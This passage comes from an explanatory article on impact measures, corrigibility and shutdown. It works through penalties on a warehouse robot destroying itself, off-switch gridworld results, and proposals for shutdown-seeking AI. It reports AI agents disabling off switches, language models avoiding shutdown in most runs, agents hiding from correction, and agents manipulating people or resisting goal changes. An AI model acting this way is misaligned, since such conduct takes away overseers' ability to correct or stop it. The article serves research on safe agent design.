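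This is surprising because subtracting the same number from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes the reversal easy to calculate. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The agent chooses the safe action because always taking it is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

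If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. The rewards still differ by 1, but death is still worth 0 and everything else is now worth less than that.

An impact penalty can shift rewards in the same way. Once the warehouse robot has finished its task, its reward is −β · d, which is negative, at each step it stays on. A large enough bonus for each step the robot still works would make that reward positive. With β = 1 and a bonus of 2, staying on for ten steps is worth 10 × (2 − 1) = 10, while immediate self-destruction is worth −3. But staying on is now also better than being switched off, which gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown. If the designer instead scores all ten steps and adds the bonus at each one, whatever happens to the robot, every option gains 20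 and their ranking doesn't change.

The size of a bonus also affects ordinary performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step that a simulated walker stays upright. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the walker struggled to learn a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it pursued the bonus and neglected the other parts of its reward.

Martin and colleagues also found that an agent learning about its environment can become too confident of surviving, because it never observes its own death. Suppose a robot gives equal odds to two theories, one in which its work is harmless and one in which each step has a 10% chance of destroying it. After 20 steps without an accident, the probability it gives the dangerous theory has fallen from 50% to about 11%, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. A robot that was in danger and survived by luck would reach the same conclusion,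 so it would underestimate the hardware penalty it risks, even with a measure that counts hardware correctly. The effect doesn't extend to actions the agent has never tried, so an agent that always stays away from a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

The paper suggests that designers could use the reversal by choosing rewards that make an agent destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, before it improves itself to a dangerous level. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction is itself a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so would be hard. For example, if the robot can reach an ending worth 0 only by burning the battery, a rule that favors stopping also favors starting a fire.

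No real computer can run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that practical agents may behave differently. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. Their objection weakens the claim that AIXI's predictions contain an estimate of its own death. It matters less for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program sets the value after a terminal state to 0.

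### Do benchmarks score the agent's own body?

A side-effect benchmark scores how much an agent disturbs a simulated world. Two widely known ones, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and SafeLife, leave the agent's own body out of that score.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small worlds a performance score that the agent can't see. Its side-effects world is the box-pushing one that Krakovna and colleagues later reused. The score in that world is the agent's ordinary reward, minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. The agent's position affects the score only through the ordinary reward, which is −1 for each step and +50 for reaching the goal.

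Another of the worlds tests whether an agent avoids danger while it is still learning. A robot has to cross an island, and if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. Leike and colleagues describe no separate penalty for breaking the robot, so it loses only the chance of reaching the goal. If the goal were out of reach, a robot that wandered for the maximum of 100 steps would score −100, while one that walked into the water on its second step would score −2.

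Another world in the same collection represents a warehouse where people sometimes interrupt the robot. An interrupted robot stays where it is and still loses 1 point per step until the episode ends, whereas in the island world the scoring ends when the robot breaks.

SafeLife's test score measures damage to green cells, which form patterns that the agent should leave alone. It depends on how far cells would have to move to turn the actual pattern into the one that would exist without the agent. A green cell displaced by one square adds about 0.2, and a destroyed one adds 1. The agent's own cell isn't green, so it doesn't count. The rules that Wainwright and Eckersley describe also give the agent no way to damage itself. The simulation continues after the agent's run, and the score averages over 1,000 further states, so an agent can't escape the score by finishing early.

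The Partnership on AI, the non-profit behind SafeLife, described the training penalty, which also skips the agent's cell, as easy to calculate but "not a good way to measure side effects". In worlds with random growth, the penalty produced large losses soon after the start of each level. This discouraged agents from moving on to new levels, since ending an episode helps an agent avoid losses only if what follows is no worse.

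A later version, SafeLife 1.2, reports both the average share of existing patterns that the agent disrupts and a combined score for performance, speed and safety, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning experiments. In the company's *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, every trained agent in one pattern-building task got a worse combined score than a dummy agent that took no actions. If SafeLife agents could break themselves, one that did so on its first step without touching a pattern would presumably score the same as the dummy.

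Recent benchmarks for language models can have the same gap. The office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* cover email, calendars and support tickets, and count any successful change to these records that the user didn't authorise as a side effect. The computer running the model is not part of the measured state. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. The scoring program checks only for changes, so a model that crashed before making any would pass all 45.

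Recent work on training robots often does the reverse, measuring harm to the robot but not to its surroundings. For two of the comparison methods in *SafeExplorer*, the safety cost is 1 each time a simulated robot ends a run in an unhealthy state and 0 if it runs out of time. A robot that knocked over a shelf but stayed upright would have a safety cost of 0. The robot car that loses points for hitting walls comes closer to covering both, but the only stated reasons for the penalty are that the car could get stuck or damaged.

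## Does self-destruction register when impact means lost ability?

Some impact measures compare what the agent can still do with what it could have done in the baseline. Self-destruction usually scores high on them, even if the designer never lists any hardware parts, because a wrecked robot can do nothing. The main exception is a measure that penalizes only gains in ability, which gives self-destruction no penalty.

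### States the robot can no longer reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, starts from how easily the agent can bring about a given state. For any two states x and y, let

ρ(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. In the undiscounted version, γ is 1, so distance doesn't matter and ρ is the highest achievable probability of the agent ever reaching y.

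The measure goes through every possible state y and asks how much less reachable it is from the actual state s than from the baseline s′. It counts any increase as 0 and takes the average over the whole set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(s′; y) − ρ(s; y), 0)

Suppose the warehouse has ten possible states. The intact robot can reach eight of them, including the one in which it lies wrecked beside the shelf. It cannot reach the other two, such as a warehouse with no roof. Once the robot has destroyed itself, it can reach only the state it is in. The reachability of seven states therefore falls from 1 to 0, while the wrecked state stays at 1 and the two unreachable states stay at 0. The undiscounted penalty is 7/10 = 0.7.

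The answer would be the same if the ten states described only the positions of parcels. The designer doesn't have to list the arm as something to preserve, because a robot without a working arm can't move parcels. But the model must include whether the arm works. If it leaves out the hardware altogether, the intact robot and the wrecked one count as the same state, so every difference in the formula is 0. This would also break the basic assumption of a Markov decision process, because the success of a command to lift a parcel would depend on something missing from the state.

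The figure of 0.7 also assumes that nothing else in the warehouse changes after the robot breaks. Reachability takes into account what other people and machines would do. If a technician is certain to repair the robot, all eight states remain reachable eventually, and the undiscounted penalty is 0. A discounted measure still penalizes the delay. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.44 if the repair takes 100 steps and an intact robot could reach any of the other states in one step. Relative reachability can therefore distinguish shutdown from self-destruction if the model includes the people who would restart or repair the machine.

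In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent build its table of reachability from experience. The agent starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other and adds a route when it finds one. This works well for self-destruction, because if no training run ever continues past the wreck, the table correctly contains no route out of it. However, the method needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

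### Goals the robot can no longer achieve

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2018, replaces the list of states with a set G of auxiliary goals. These can be random, and the agent doesn't pursue them. They serve only to measure what it could do. If V_g(s) is the best the agent could do at goal g by pursuing it from state s onwards, the deviation is

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

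Suppose the warehouse robot has three auxiliary goals: stacking parcels, sweeping the floor and photographing the shelves. Its ability to achieve them is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. If it destroys itself, all three values fall to 0, and the mean absolute change is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5.

The penalty for partial damage depends on what the damage prevents the robot from doing. If the robot unplugs an arm that it needs for stacking and sweeping but not for photographs, the penalty is (0.6 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.37. There is no penalty for denting its casing or for burning out a spare battery it would never have needed, although a measure that included the battery as a feature would count the loss of the battery.

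Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total utility that would be attainable after a no-op, then multiply the result by a weight λ. For the self-destroying robot, the ratio is 1.5/1.5 = 1. Complete self-destruction always gives a ratio of 1 in this version, because the robot loses all the utility it could have attained. The penalty is then λ, which was 0.67 by default in their experiments, so a robot that could earn a reward of 1 by destroying itself would still have a net gain of 0.33.

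The agents incurred a penalty of λ without breaking anything, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left no auxiliary goal attainable. The net reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished the task. The measure counted completing the task as a total loss of ability, just as it would count self-destruction.

In Turner's 2018 version, an agent's attainable utility is explicitly 0 after deactivation, whatever its goal. A goal is any computable rule that scores the agent's history of actions and observations between 0 and 1. Turner stipulated that a deactivated agent receives an empty tape from then on, and that every goal gives an empty tape a score of 0.

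If the three goals consisted only of penalties, self-destruction would count as a gain in ability, just as death is attractive to an agent with negative rewards. Scoring every goal between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

An empty tape looks the same whether the machine is switched off or burnt out, which creates a loophole. In one of Turner's examples, an agent could reach any of three squares, but a person is 95% likely to switch it off. If the agent switches itself off, it loses an ability it would probably have lost anyway, so its expected ability changes by only 0.05 instead of 1. Self-destruction would also change it by only 0.05. If the model treats the warehouse robot's nightly shutdown as permanent, the robot could burn out its computer just before closing time with almost no penalty, even though it would otherwise have been back at work in the morning. Turner's open questions include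 how an agent should reason about being shut off and then reactivated.

### A fire costs no more than a flat battery

Relative reachability was meant to improve on a simpler measure, which penalized the box-pushing agent equally for a recoverable push and a permanent jam. Self-destruction brings that fault back, because once the robot can do nothing, further damage can't reduce its abilities.

If the robot destroys itself quietly, its three attainable utilities fall to 0. The same happens if it starts a battery fire that also burns the shelf and the floor, so both acts score 0.5. Relative reachability gives both acts 0.7, as long as the intact robot could also have started the fire. The simple count of all changed features did better because it gave the fire a higher score than quiet self-destruction.

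Including the technician in the model restores part of the difference. The fire then gets a higher penalty, because a repaired robot could use an intact shelf but not a burnt one. If the model leaves out repair, these measures give a robot that is going to destroy itself anyway no reason to spare its surroundings.

### Losses, gains and absolute changes

Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into one general form:

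d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a state to reach or a goal to achieve, wₓ is its weight, and the summary function f determines how differences count. The baseline value comes first in each difference, so a positive difference is a loss. Relative reachability counts losses and sets gains to 0. Attainable utility preservation normally takes the absolute value, which penalizes both gains and losses. A designer could also penalize gains alone, or let gains cancel losses.

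The table applies these four choices to the robot's three goals, with invented values for two changes of equipment.

| What the robot does | Stacking, sweeping, photographing | Losses only | All changes | Gains only | Losses minus gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fits a stronger arm | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
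| Swaps its broom for a better camera | 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every column except "gains only" shows a penalty for self-destruction. Counting all changes instead of only losses doesn't affect that penalty, but it does matter for upgrades and for escaping shutdown, which is why Turner and colleagues chose absolute changes.

Most published versions penalize losses in some form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* averages only the negative changes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* penalizes changes in the ability to achieve a single random goal, which is enough to register self-destruction if the working agent could achieve that goal to some degree. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a signed difference, like the one in the last column, that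 penalizes losses and credits gains.

A measure can have the right summary function and still miss the hardware. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses absolute changes partly to discourage an agent from switching itself off. But the one-step formula compares the expected scores of two states rather than how well the agent could do from each, so the hardware counts only if the designer includes a score that depends on it. Nayebi suggests a score for preserving the power supply. If that were the only one of ten scores to change when the robot ruined its battery, the penalty would be at most 0.1.

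The gains-only version comes from a proposal that Turner made in 2020 for very capable agents, whose main danger would be that they gain power over people. It drops the auxiliary goals and measures the agent's ability at its own task. Let V be the best the agent could do at that task, V(a) its expected value after action a, and V(∅) its expected value after a no-op. The penalty is

λ · max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) / D

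D is what the agent would lose by idling for one step instead of acting. If the action destroys the agent, V(a) is 0. V(∅) is at least 0 if rewards are never negative, so the agent would lose nothing by idling and the penalty is 0.

Turner left losses out of the penalty for two reasons. First, an agent rewarded for its task already has a reason to stay able to do it. Second, the penalty should not discourage cautious plans, which often reduce how well the agent could do at its task. Both reasons make sense while the robot has work left, but they are weaker at the last moment of a job. If the robot can put its final parcel on the shelf only by ramming the shelf so hard that its computer breaks, doing so earns the full reward and loses no future reward, and the damage adds nothing to the penalty.

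After the delivery, the robot has nothing left to earn, so idling loses nothing and D is 0, which leaves the formula undefined. Turner's proposal has a separate rule for this case, under which the agent should do nothing. That rule keeps the robot intact, but the robot would lose this protection if a programmer replaced the zero with a small positive number to avoid dividing by it.

Under this version, an agent may even benefit from weakening itself. Turner thought the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible was probably one of the main remaining problems. Stuart Armstrong raised the related objection that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can lower its measured ability whenever it likes, for instance by building a subagent that pursues the task while holding it back. A robot that handed its work to another machine and then crippled itself would look harmless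 by this measure.

A penalty on the level of ability would even reward self-destruction, because the intact robot would incur a penalty of 0.5 at every step and the wrecked robot would incur none. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty of this kind, on an agent's influence.

### Does the robot's ability stand in for ours?

Measuring what an agent can do makes sense if people will want to use it for something else later. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hoped that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals also keeps its ability to pursue the correct one. This argument applies easily to self-destruction, which removes the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal, including the one its designers should have given it.

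The signed difference comes from a formal model of this situation. An agent knows only a range of goals that people might have, until a person tells it the true one at some random later step. Until then, it does best by balancing the average reward over those goals against its ability to pursue whichever goal arrives. Turner and colleagues compare this to a driver who has no passenger yet and waits somewhere convenient for many possible trips. The warehouse robot is in much the same position after its delivery. If p is the chance at each step that its next orders arrive, lost ability has a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 1 for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for p = 0.01. In this model, a robot that is unlikely to receive another order has little reason to keep itself in working condition.

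The robot's ability is still not the same as that of the people around it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this objection with Turner in a 2021 interview. A broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot can no longer do anything with it. Turner answered that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. Turner added that the robot's ability doesn't always measure people's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. People's range of actions is also much harder to quantify than a robot's.

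Self-destruction removes one of the conditions in Turner's answer, because a wrecked robot can't do the right thing. How much people lose then depends on facts about them that the measure leaves out. Suppose one robot stands in a closed warehouse that its owner is about to clear, and an identical robot is the only machine that can fetch medicine for a nearby hospital at night. Each could achieve the three auxiliary goals at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so each scores 0.5 for destroying itself, even though losing the first would hardly matter to people and losing the second could kill someone.

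The measure can also give the more harmful self-destruction a lower score. Suppose the hospital depends on an old robot that could achieve the three goals at only 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Its self-destruction scores 0.05, a tenth of the score for the versatile robot that nobody needs. Dividing by total ability, as Turner and colleagues do, brings both scores to 1, so losing the hospital's robot still doesn't score higher.

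*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) helps explain why. It proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the person affected, changing which outcomes count as harmful makes no difference to what it learns. This applies to a penalty calculated only from the robot's abilities, since that penalty is the same whether or not a patient is waiting. Balogh's simulation instead scores actions by what happens to people who ask for water, giving 1 for relief, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning, so a machine that broke down there would cause harm only if somebody needed it.

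A designer can use the weights to bring some of this information into an ability measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. If fetching medicine were a fourth goal, attainable at 0.9 and with half the total weight, the hospital robot's self-destruction would score 0.45 plus half its earlier score. This works only if the designer knows that people depend on the robot for medicine, and a general impact measure was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Changing the weights also has no effect on this score in the version that divides by total ability, because losing all ability scores 1 whatever the weights are.

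Another difficulty is that the proxy overstates people's loss when the robot is easy to replace. If the owner can buy an identical robot the next morning, people lose only one night's work and the price of the machine. The wrecked robot's attainable utilities are still 0, because they describe what that particular agent can do. The proxy works best when people act mainly through one agent that they can correct but not easily replace.

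An agent can also preserve its own abilities to people's disadvantage. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so it can better pursue its current objective, or may move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

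## Does counting the hardware give the agent a reason to resist shutdown?

Counting the hardware can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, because a penalty that discourages a robot from wrecking itself may also discourage it from letting people switch it off. The risk is greatest with measures of ability, since a robot can do nothing once it is wrecked or switched off. Much also depends on the baseline. Losing power counts as damage if the measure compares the robot with a running version of itself. If the baseline is a version that people have already switched off, the measure penalizes neither shutdown nor self-destruction.

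Measures that count listed features can distinguish switching off from self-destruction. In the earlier count of six features, switching off changed none and quiet self-destruction changed three. This distinction fails if the designer also lists "running" as a feature, or if people want to do more than press a switch. For example, a technician might come to remove the robot's battery for recycling. Under the starting-state baseline, a missing battery counts as a change, so the robot can lower its penalty by stopping the technician. Under the inaction baseline, the battery is also missing from the world used for comparison, so stopping the technician would create a difference.

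### A shutdown already on the way

Suppose a technician will switch the warehouse robot off for good in one minute unless the robot disables its off switch. The robot's average ability at its three auxiliary goals is 0.5 while it is on and 0 once it is off. The table shows the deviation just after the minute is up. The baseline ability is 0.5 if the baseline is the starting state and 0 if it is inaction, since an idle robot would be off by then.

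| What the robot does | Starting state, losses only or all changes | Inaction, losses only | Inaction, all changes | Inaction, losses minus gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys itself first | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disables the off switch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the starting-state baseline, disabling the switch is the only option without a penalty. Under the inaction baseline with a penalty on losses, none of the three options is penalized, so even a tiny reward for further work makes disabling the switch the best choice. Letting gains cancel losses is worse, because the robot then earns a bonus for avoiding shutdown. Only a penalty on all changes discourages the robot from disabling the switch.

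Turner and colleagues chose to penalise all changes because of cases like this. Their example is a factory robot that hides so that nobody can correct it. They wanted an agent to have a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down. A penalty on all changes achieves this as long as nobody is about to switch the robot off, because the robot then receives a penalty of 0.5 for destroying itself. Once shutdown is about to happen, that penalty disappears, and accepting shutdown does not rank above self-destruction in any column of the table.

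The result also depends on the reason for the shutdown. Suppose the technician decides to switch the robot off because it spilled oil. Had the robot idled since the start, it would still be running, so the inaction baseline has an ability of 0.5. Disabling the switch now restores the robot to that level, while accepting shutdown leaves a deviation of 0.5 for as long as the scoring continues. The stepwise baseline handles this case better because it penalizes the robot for the expected shutdown when it spills the oil. From the next step onwards, the shutdown is part of the baseline, so escaping it counts as a gain.

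### The off-switch gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested agents facing a pending shutdown in a small gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. An off switch ends the episode after two time steps unless the agent disables the switch by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, and disabling it takes 2 points off a performance score that the agent never sees. Doing nothing is best because it scores 0, while disabling the switch and reaching the goal scores 1 − 2 = −1.

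Krakovna and colleagues reused this gridworld, under the name Survival Incentive, to compare more combinations of baseline and deviation measure. The table combines the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | What the measure penalises | Original experiment | Repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Losses only | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |
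| Inaction | All changes | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Disabled the switch | Not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | All changes | Left it alone if the agent simulated later steps | Not tested |
| Starting state | Losses only | Not tested | Left it alone |
| Starting state | All changes | Disabled the switch | Left it alone |

The inaction rows agree with the reasoning about the warehouse robot and are the most convincing part of the repeat experiment. For each variant, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the weight with the best hidden score. In this gridworld, a heavy penalty can produce a good score by making the agent inactive, so a success proves little. A failure is stronger evidence because it means that none of the eight weights protected the switch.

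Simulating later steps mattered because an idle agent's attainable utility includes what it could do next. Turner and colleagues explain this with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. If later points are discounted by a factor γ per step, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ). Idling for one step has a value of γ/(1 − γ), only 1 less, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. With γ = 0.996, as in their experiments, comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give a difference of 250. An agent that learned without a model of its world made the one-step comparison and disabled the switch. The successful agents predicted the result of idling until step nine, by which time an untouched switch would have ended the episode.

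The two experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to delayed effects as well. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1, and at those weights agents never finish a task. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The agents also made different comparisons, which may have contributed to the different results. Turner's agent compared its starting abilities with those it predicted for step nine, so accepting shutdown looked like a near-total loss. Krakovna's agents compared the starting state with the current one, and an early end to the episode may have spared them further penalties.

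Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results because their method for comparing simulated futures assumes a deterministic world, and this gridworld isn't deterministic. They note that their findings don't carry over to the interruption test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. A real robot is more like that stuck agent, since it still stands in the warehouse after someone switches it off. Krakovna and colleagues also caution that penalizing all changes can discourage desirable changes more than penalizing losses does.

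Both experiments are small and now mainly of historical interest. They used simple learning and planning agents in one tiny room. The shutdown came on schedule regardless of how the agent had behaved, so the experiments couldn't test a case like the oil spill.

More recent tests involve language models without an impact penalty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models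 that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad finds the original behaviour unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A robot could likewise resist shutdown to complete its task, even if its impact penalty gave it no reason to.

### Between resisting shutdown and seeking it

An agent that prefers to stay on has a reason to keep its off switch from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to press it. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under conditions that seem innocuous, such as consistent preferences and no special concern about tampering with the switch, an agent will often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, even when that means giving up other things it values. An impact penalty adds another reason to prefer one outcome over the other, and the agent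 has no preference only if all its reasons balance exactly.

Thorstad objects that the main theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent may also care about complying, like a dog that wants to eat something off the pavement but drops it when told to. This is a fair point about agents in general, but an ability measure has no term for beliefs about harm or for caring about compliance. The warehouse robot gets the same score for losing power whether the technician asked it to shut down or unplugged it by accident.

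Thorstad also describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained gridworld agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Training rewards them for choosing short and long runs equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. However, such an agent will choose the short run half the time even if the long one would yield far more coins, a drawback Thorstad calls a "safety tax".

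This kind of neutrality doesn't protect the hardware either. If a robot could shorten its run only by burning out its computer, and it chose short and long runs equally often, it would burn out the computer half the time.

### Ranking deference above everything else

Nayebi instead scores the agent on who decides to switch it off. The aim is a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five scores, which reward, in order of importance, deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, low impact and success at its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart to stop the agent from giving up deference for a better result at its task.

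In the simplest version, the agent plays a single round. It can act immediately, which disables the off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. Waiting scores +1 for deference whatever the person decides, and each of the other two moves scores −1. The agent therefore loses no deference points if a person shuts it down, but it does if it shuts itself down. The ability measures in the table couldn't distinguish these two kinds of shutdown.

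Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an agent that maximises the total will always wait, leave the switch usable, tell the truth and minimise its impact, and will pursue its task only within those limits. For example, suppose that task scores lie between −1 and 1 and that the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The lowest total for an agent that waits is 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, if it also lies, has the maximum impact and fails at its task. The highest total for an agent that switches itself off is −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, which is still lower.

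That margin is thin. Nayebi also gives an upper limit on how often an agent with imperfectly learned scores will fail. With these weights, a combined learning and planning error of 0.01 allows failures in up to 11% of cases. Larger gaps between the weights would lower that limit. Much of the guarantee comes from rewarding the agent directly for waiting, so a designer still has to reliably teach it what counts as waiting.

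The design covers some of the irreversible acts an agent could perform on itself better than others. The low-impact score is a form of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs about a world it can only partly observe. It covers only the features the designer chooses. One suggested feature is whether the agent's five scores and their weights are unchanged, so an agent that rewrote its own values would incur a penalty.

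Physical damage is harder to detect. Nayebi's state consists of the agent's surroundings and a record of whether the agent is on or off, so a burnt-out robot would just count as off. The score for keeping the switch usable could also miss the damage, because it measures whether an order to switch off would leave the agent off, and a burnt-out robot is already off.

In this design, self-destruction scores badly mainly because the robot didn't wait for approval. If the robot proposes a lift that will ruin its motor, and a person approves it without realising this, the robot still gets +1 for deference. The low-impact score can register the damage only if it includes a feature that depends on the motor.

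Nayebi also changed the baseline between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, doing nothing left the whole world unchanged, so the baseline couldn't include a shutdown that a person was about to carry out. The version published in February 2026 uses a stepwise inaction baseline, in which people and surroundings carry on while the agent does nothing, so the comparison can include a pending shutdown.

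The proofs extend to many rounds and limit the probability of failure, but they don't cover an agent whose values someone has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi also notes that extending the low-impact score to robots, which can move in a continuous range of ways, is still in progress.

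### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI its own shutdown as its only final goal. To get useful work from it, designers block its access to shutdown until it has done what they asked. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. An AI that can't break the code has to earn access by working. If it learns to hack, it will use that skill to open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal serves as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

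Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages to shutdown as a goal. It is easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing, and an AI can complete it. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to check its count, but one that has shut down can't do anything more.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as computing activity that falls below a threshold, and a melted processor would meet that definition as well as one that someone had switched off. They acknowledge that an AI with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself. An AI that aims to shut down temporarily may also set up defences to protect itself while it is off. They think an AI that aims to shut down permanently has less reason to do this, but the goal of permanent shutdown could make self-destruction more attractive, because a technician can't restart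 a robot that has burnt out its computer as they could one that has only switched itself off.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) asks for shutdown that is quick and graceful, with little effect on the world. The AI would run inside a weak barrier that it should be able to escape if it has any worrying ability. A simple off button would lie just outside, and a much stronger barrier would surround both the weak barrier and the button. An AI whose only goal was to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose only goal was to be off might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

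Conitzer adds that a better impact measure would help specify that the AI should press the button and do nothing else. If the measure counts hardware features, switching off has a lower penalty than quiet self-destruction or a battery fire, which steers a shutdown-seeking robot towards its switch. An ability measure that treats shutdown as permanent gives all three the same score.

The best-known objection to shutdown-seeking AI comes from Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, because the AI ends up off and its designers can try again. If an AI produced disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers could make misbehaviour a slower route to shutdown than honest work, for instance by first reducing the AI's computing power until it could do almost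 nothing. This reply is less persuasive for a heavy machine such as a warehouse robot, which might find that driving at someone is the fastest way to make them press the switch.

Goldstein and Robinson also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to change its goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without that goal. Such an AI can therefore accept shutdown and still be hard to correct.

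Conitzer raises concerns about both the AI and the people in charge. The AI may develop goals of its own, put off shutdown until it has finished its other work, or neglect that work while it looks for a way to shut itself down. After an unexpected shutdown, people may strengthen the inner barrier and restart the AI, which defeats the purpose of the safeguard. An informal proof that the scheme prevents dangerous AI needs strong assumptions, including that people stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. People may also come to depend on an AI that has failed for years to reach its shutdown button. A hospital that relied on such a robot to fetch medicine could lose the robot when it finally reached the button.

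## What does destroying a robot or a data centre do to its surroundings?

Destroying a machine affects things outside it however widely the designer draws the boundary of the agent's hardware, though the boundary changes how much of the damage counts as external. If only the computer chip belongs to the agent, a burning battery is part of the environment. If the agent includes a whole data centre, with its batteries, cables and walls, smoke from a fire still drifts over other people's houses and customers still lose the services they were using.

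Destroying a robot can have very little effect on its surroundings. The earlier example of the warehouse robot quietly destroying itself assumed no external change, but this was an idealisation, because an overheated computer warms the air and somebody has to remove the wreck. A measure that lists only the shelf, the floor and the charging point misses both effects, which does little harm. Fires and data centres that stop working have larger effects, and an external-only measure, which leaves out all hardware features, registers some kinds of effect more easily than others.

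| Effect of the destruction | What changes outside the machine | Does an external-only measure register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, fire and toxic gas | Air, buildings and stored goods | Yes, if it lists them |
| Debris | Streets and neighbouring property | Yes, if it covers a large enough area |
| Danger to people nearby | Their health, and whether they can stay at home | Yes, if it lists them |
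| Lost data and services | The work of people who may be far away | Only if it covers those people or services |
| Loss of the machine | The owner's wealth | No, unless it lists the owner's money |

### Fire, gas and debris

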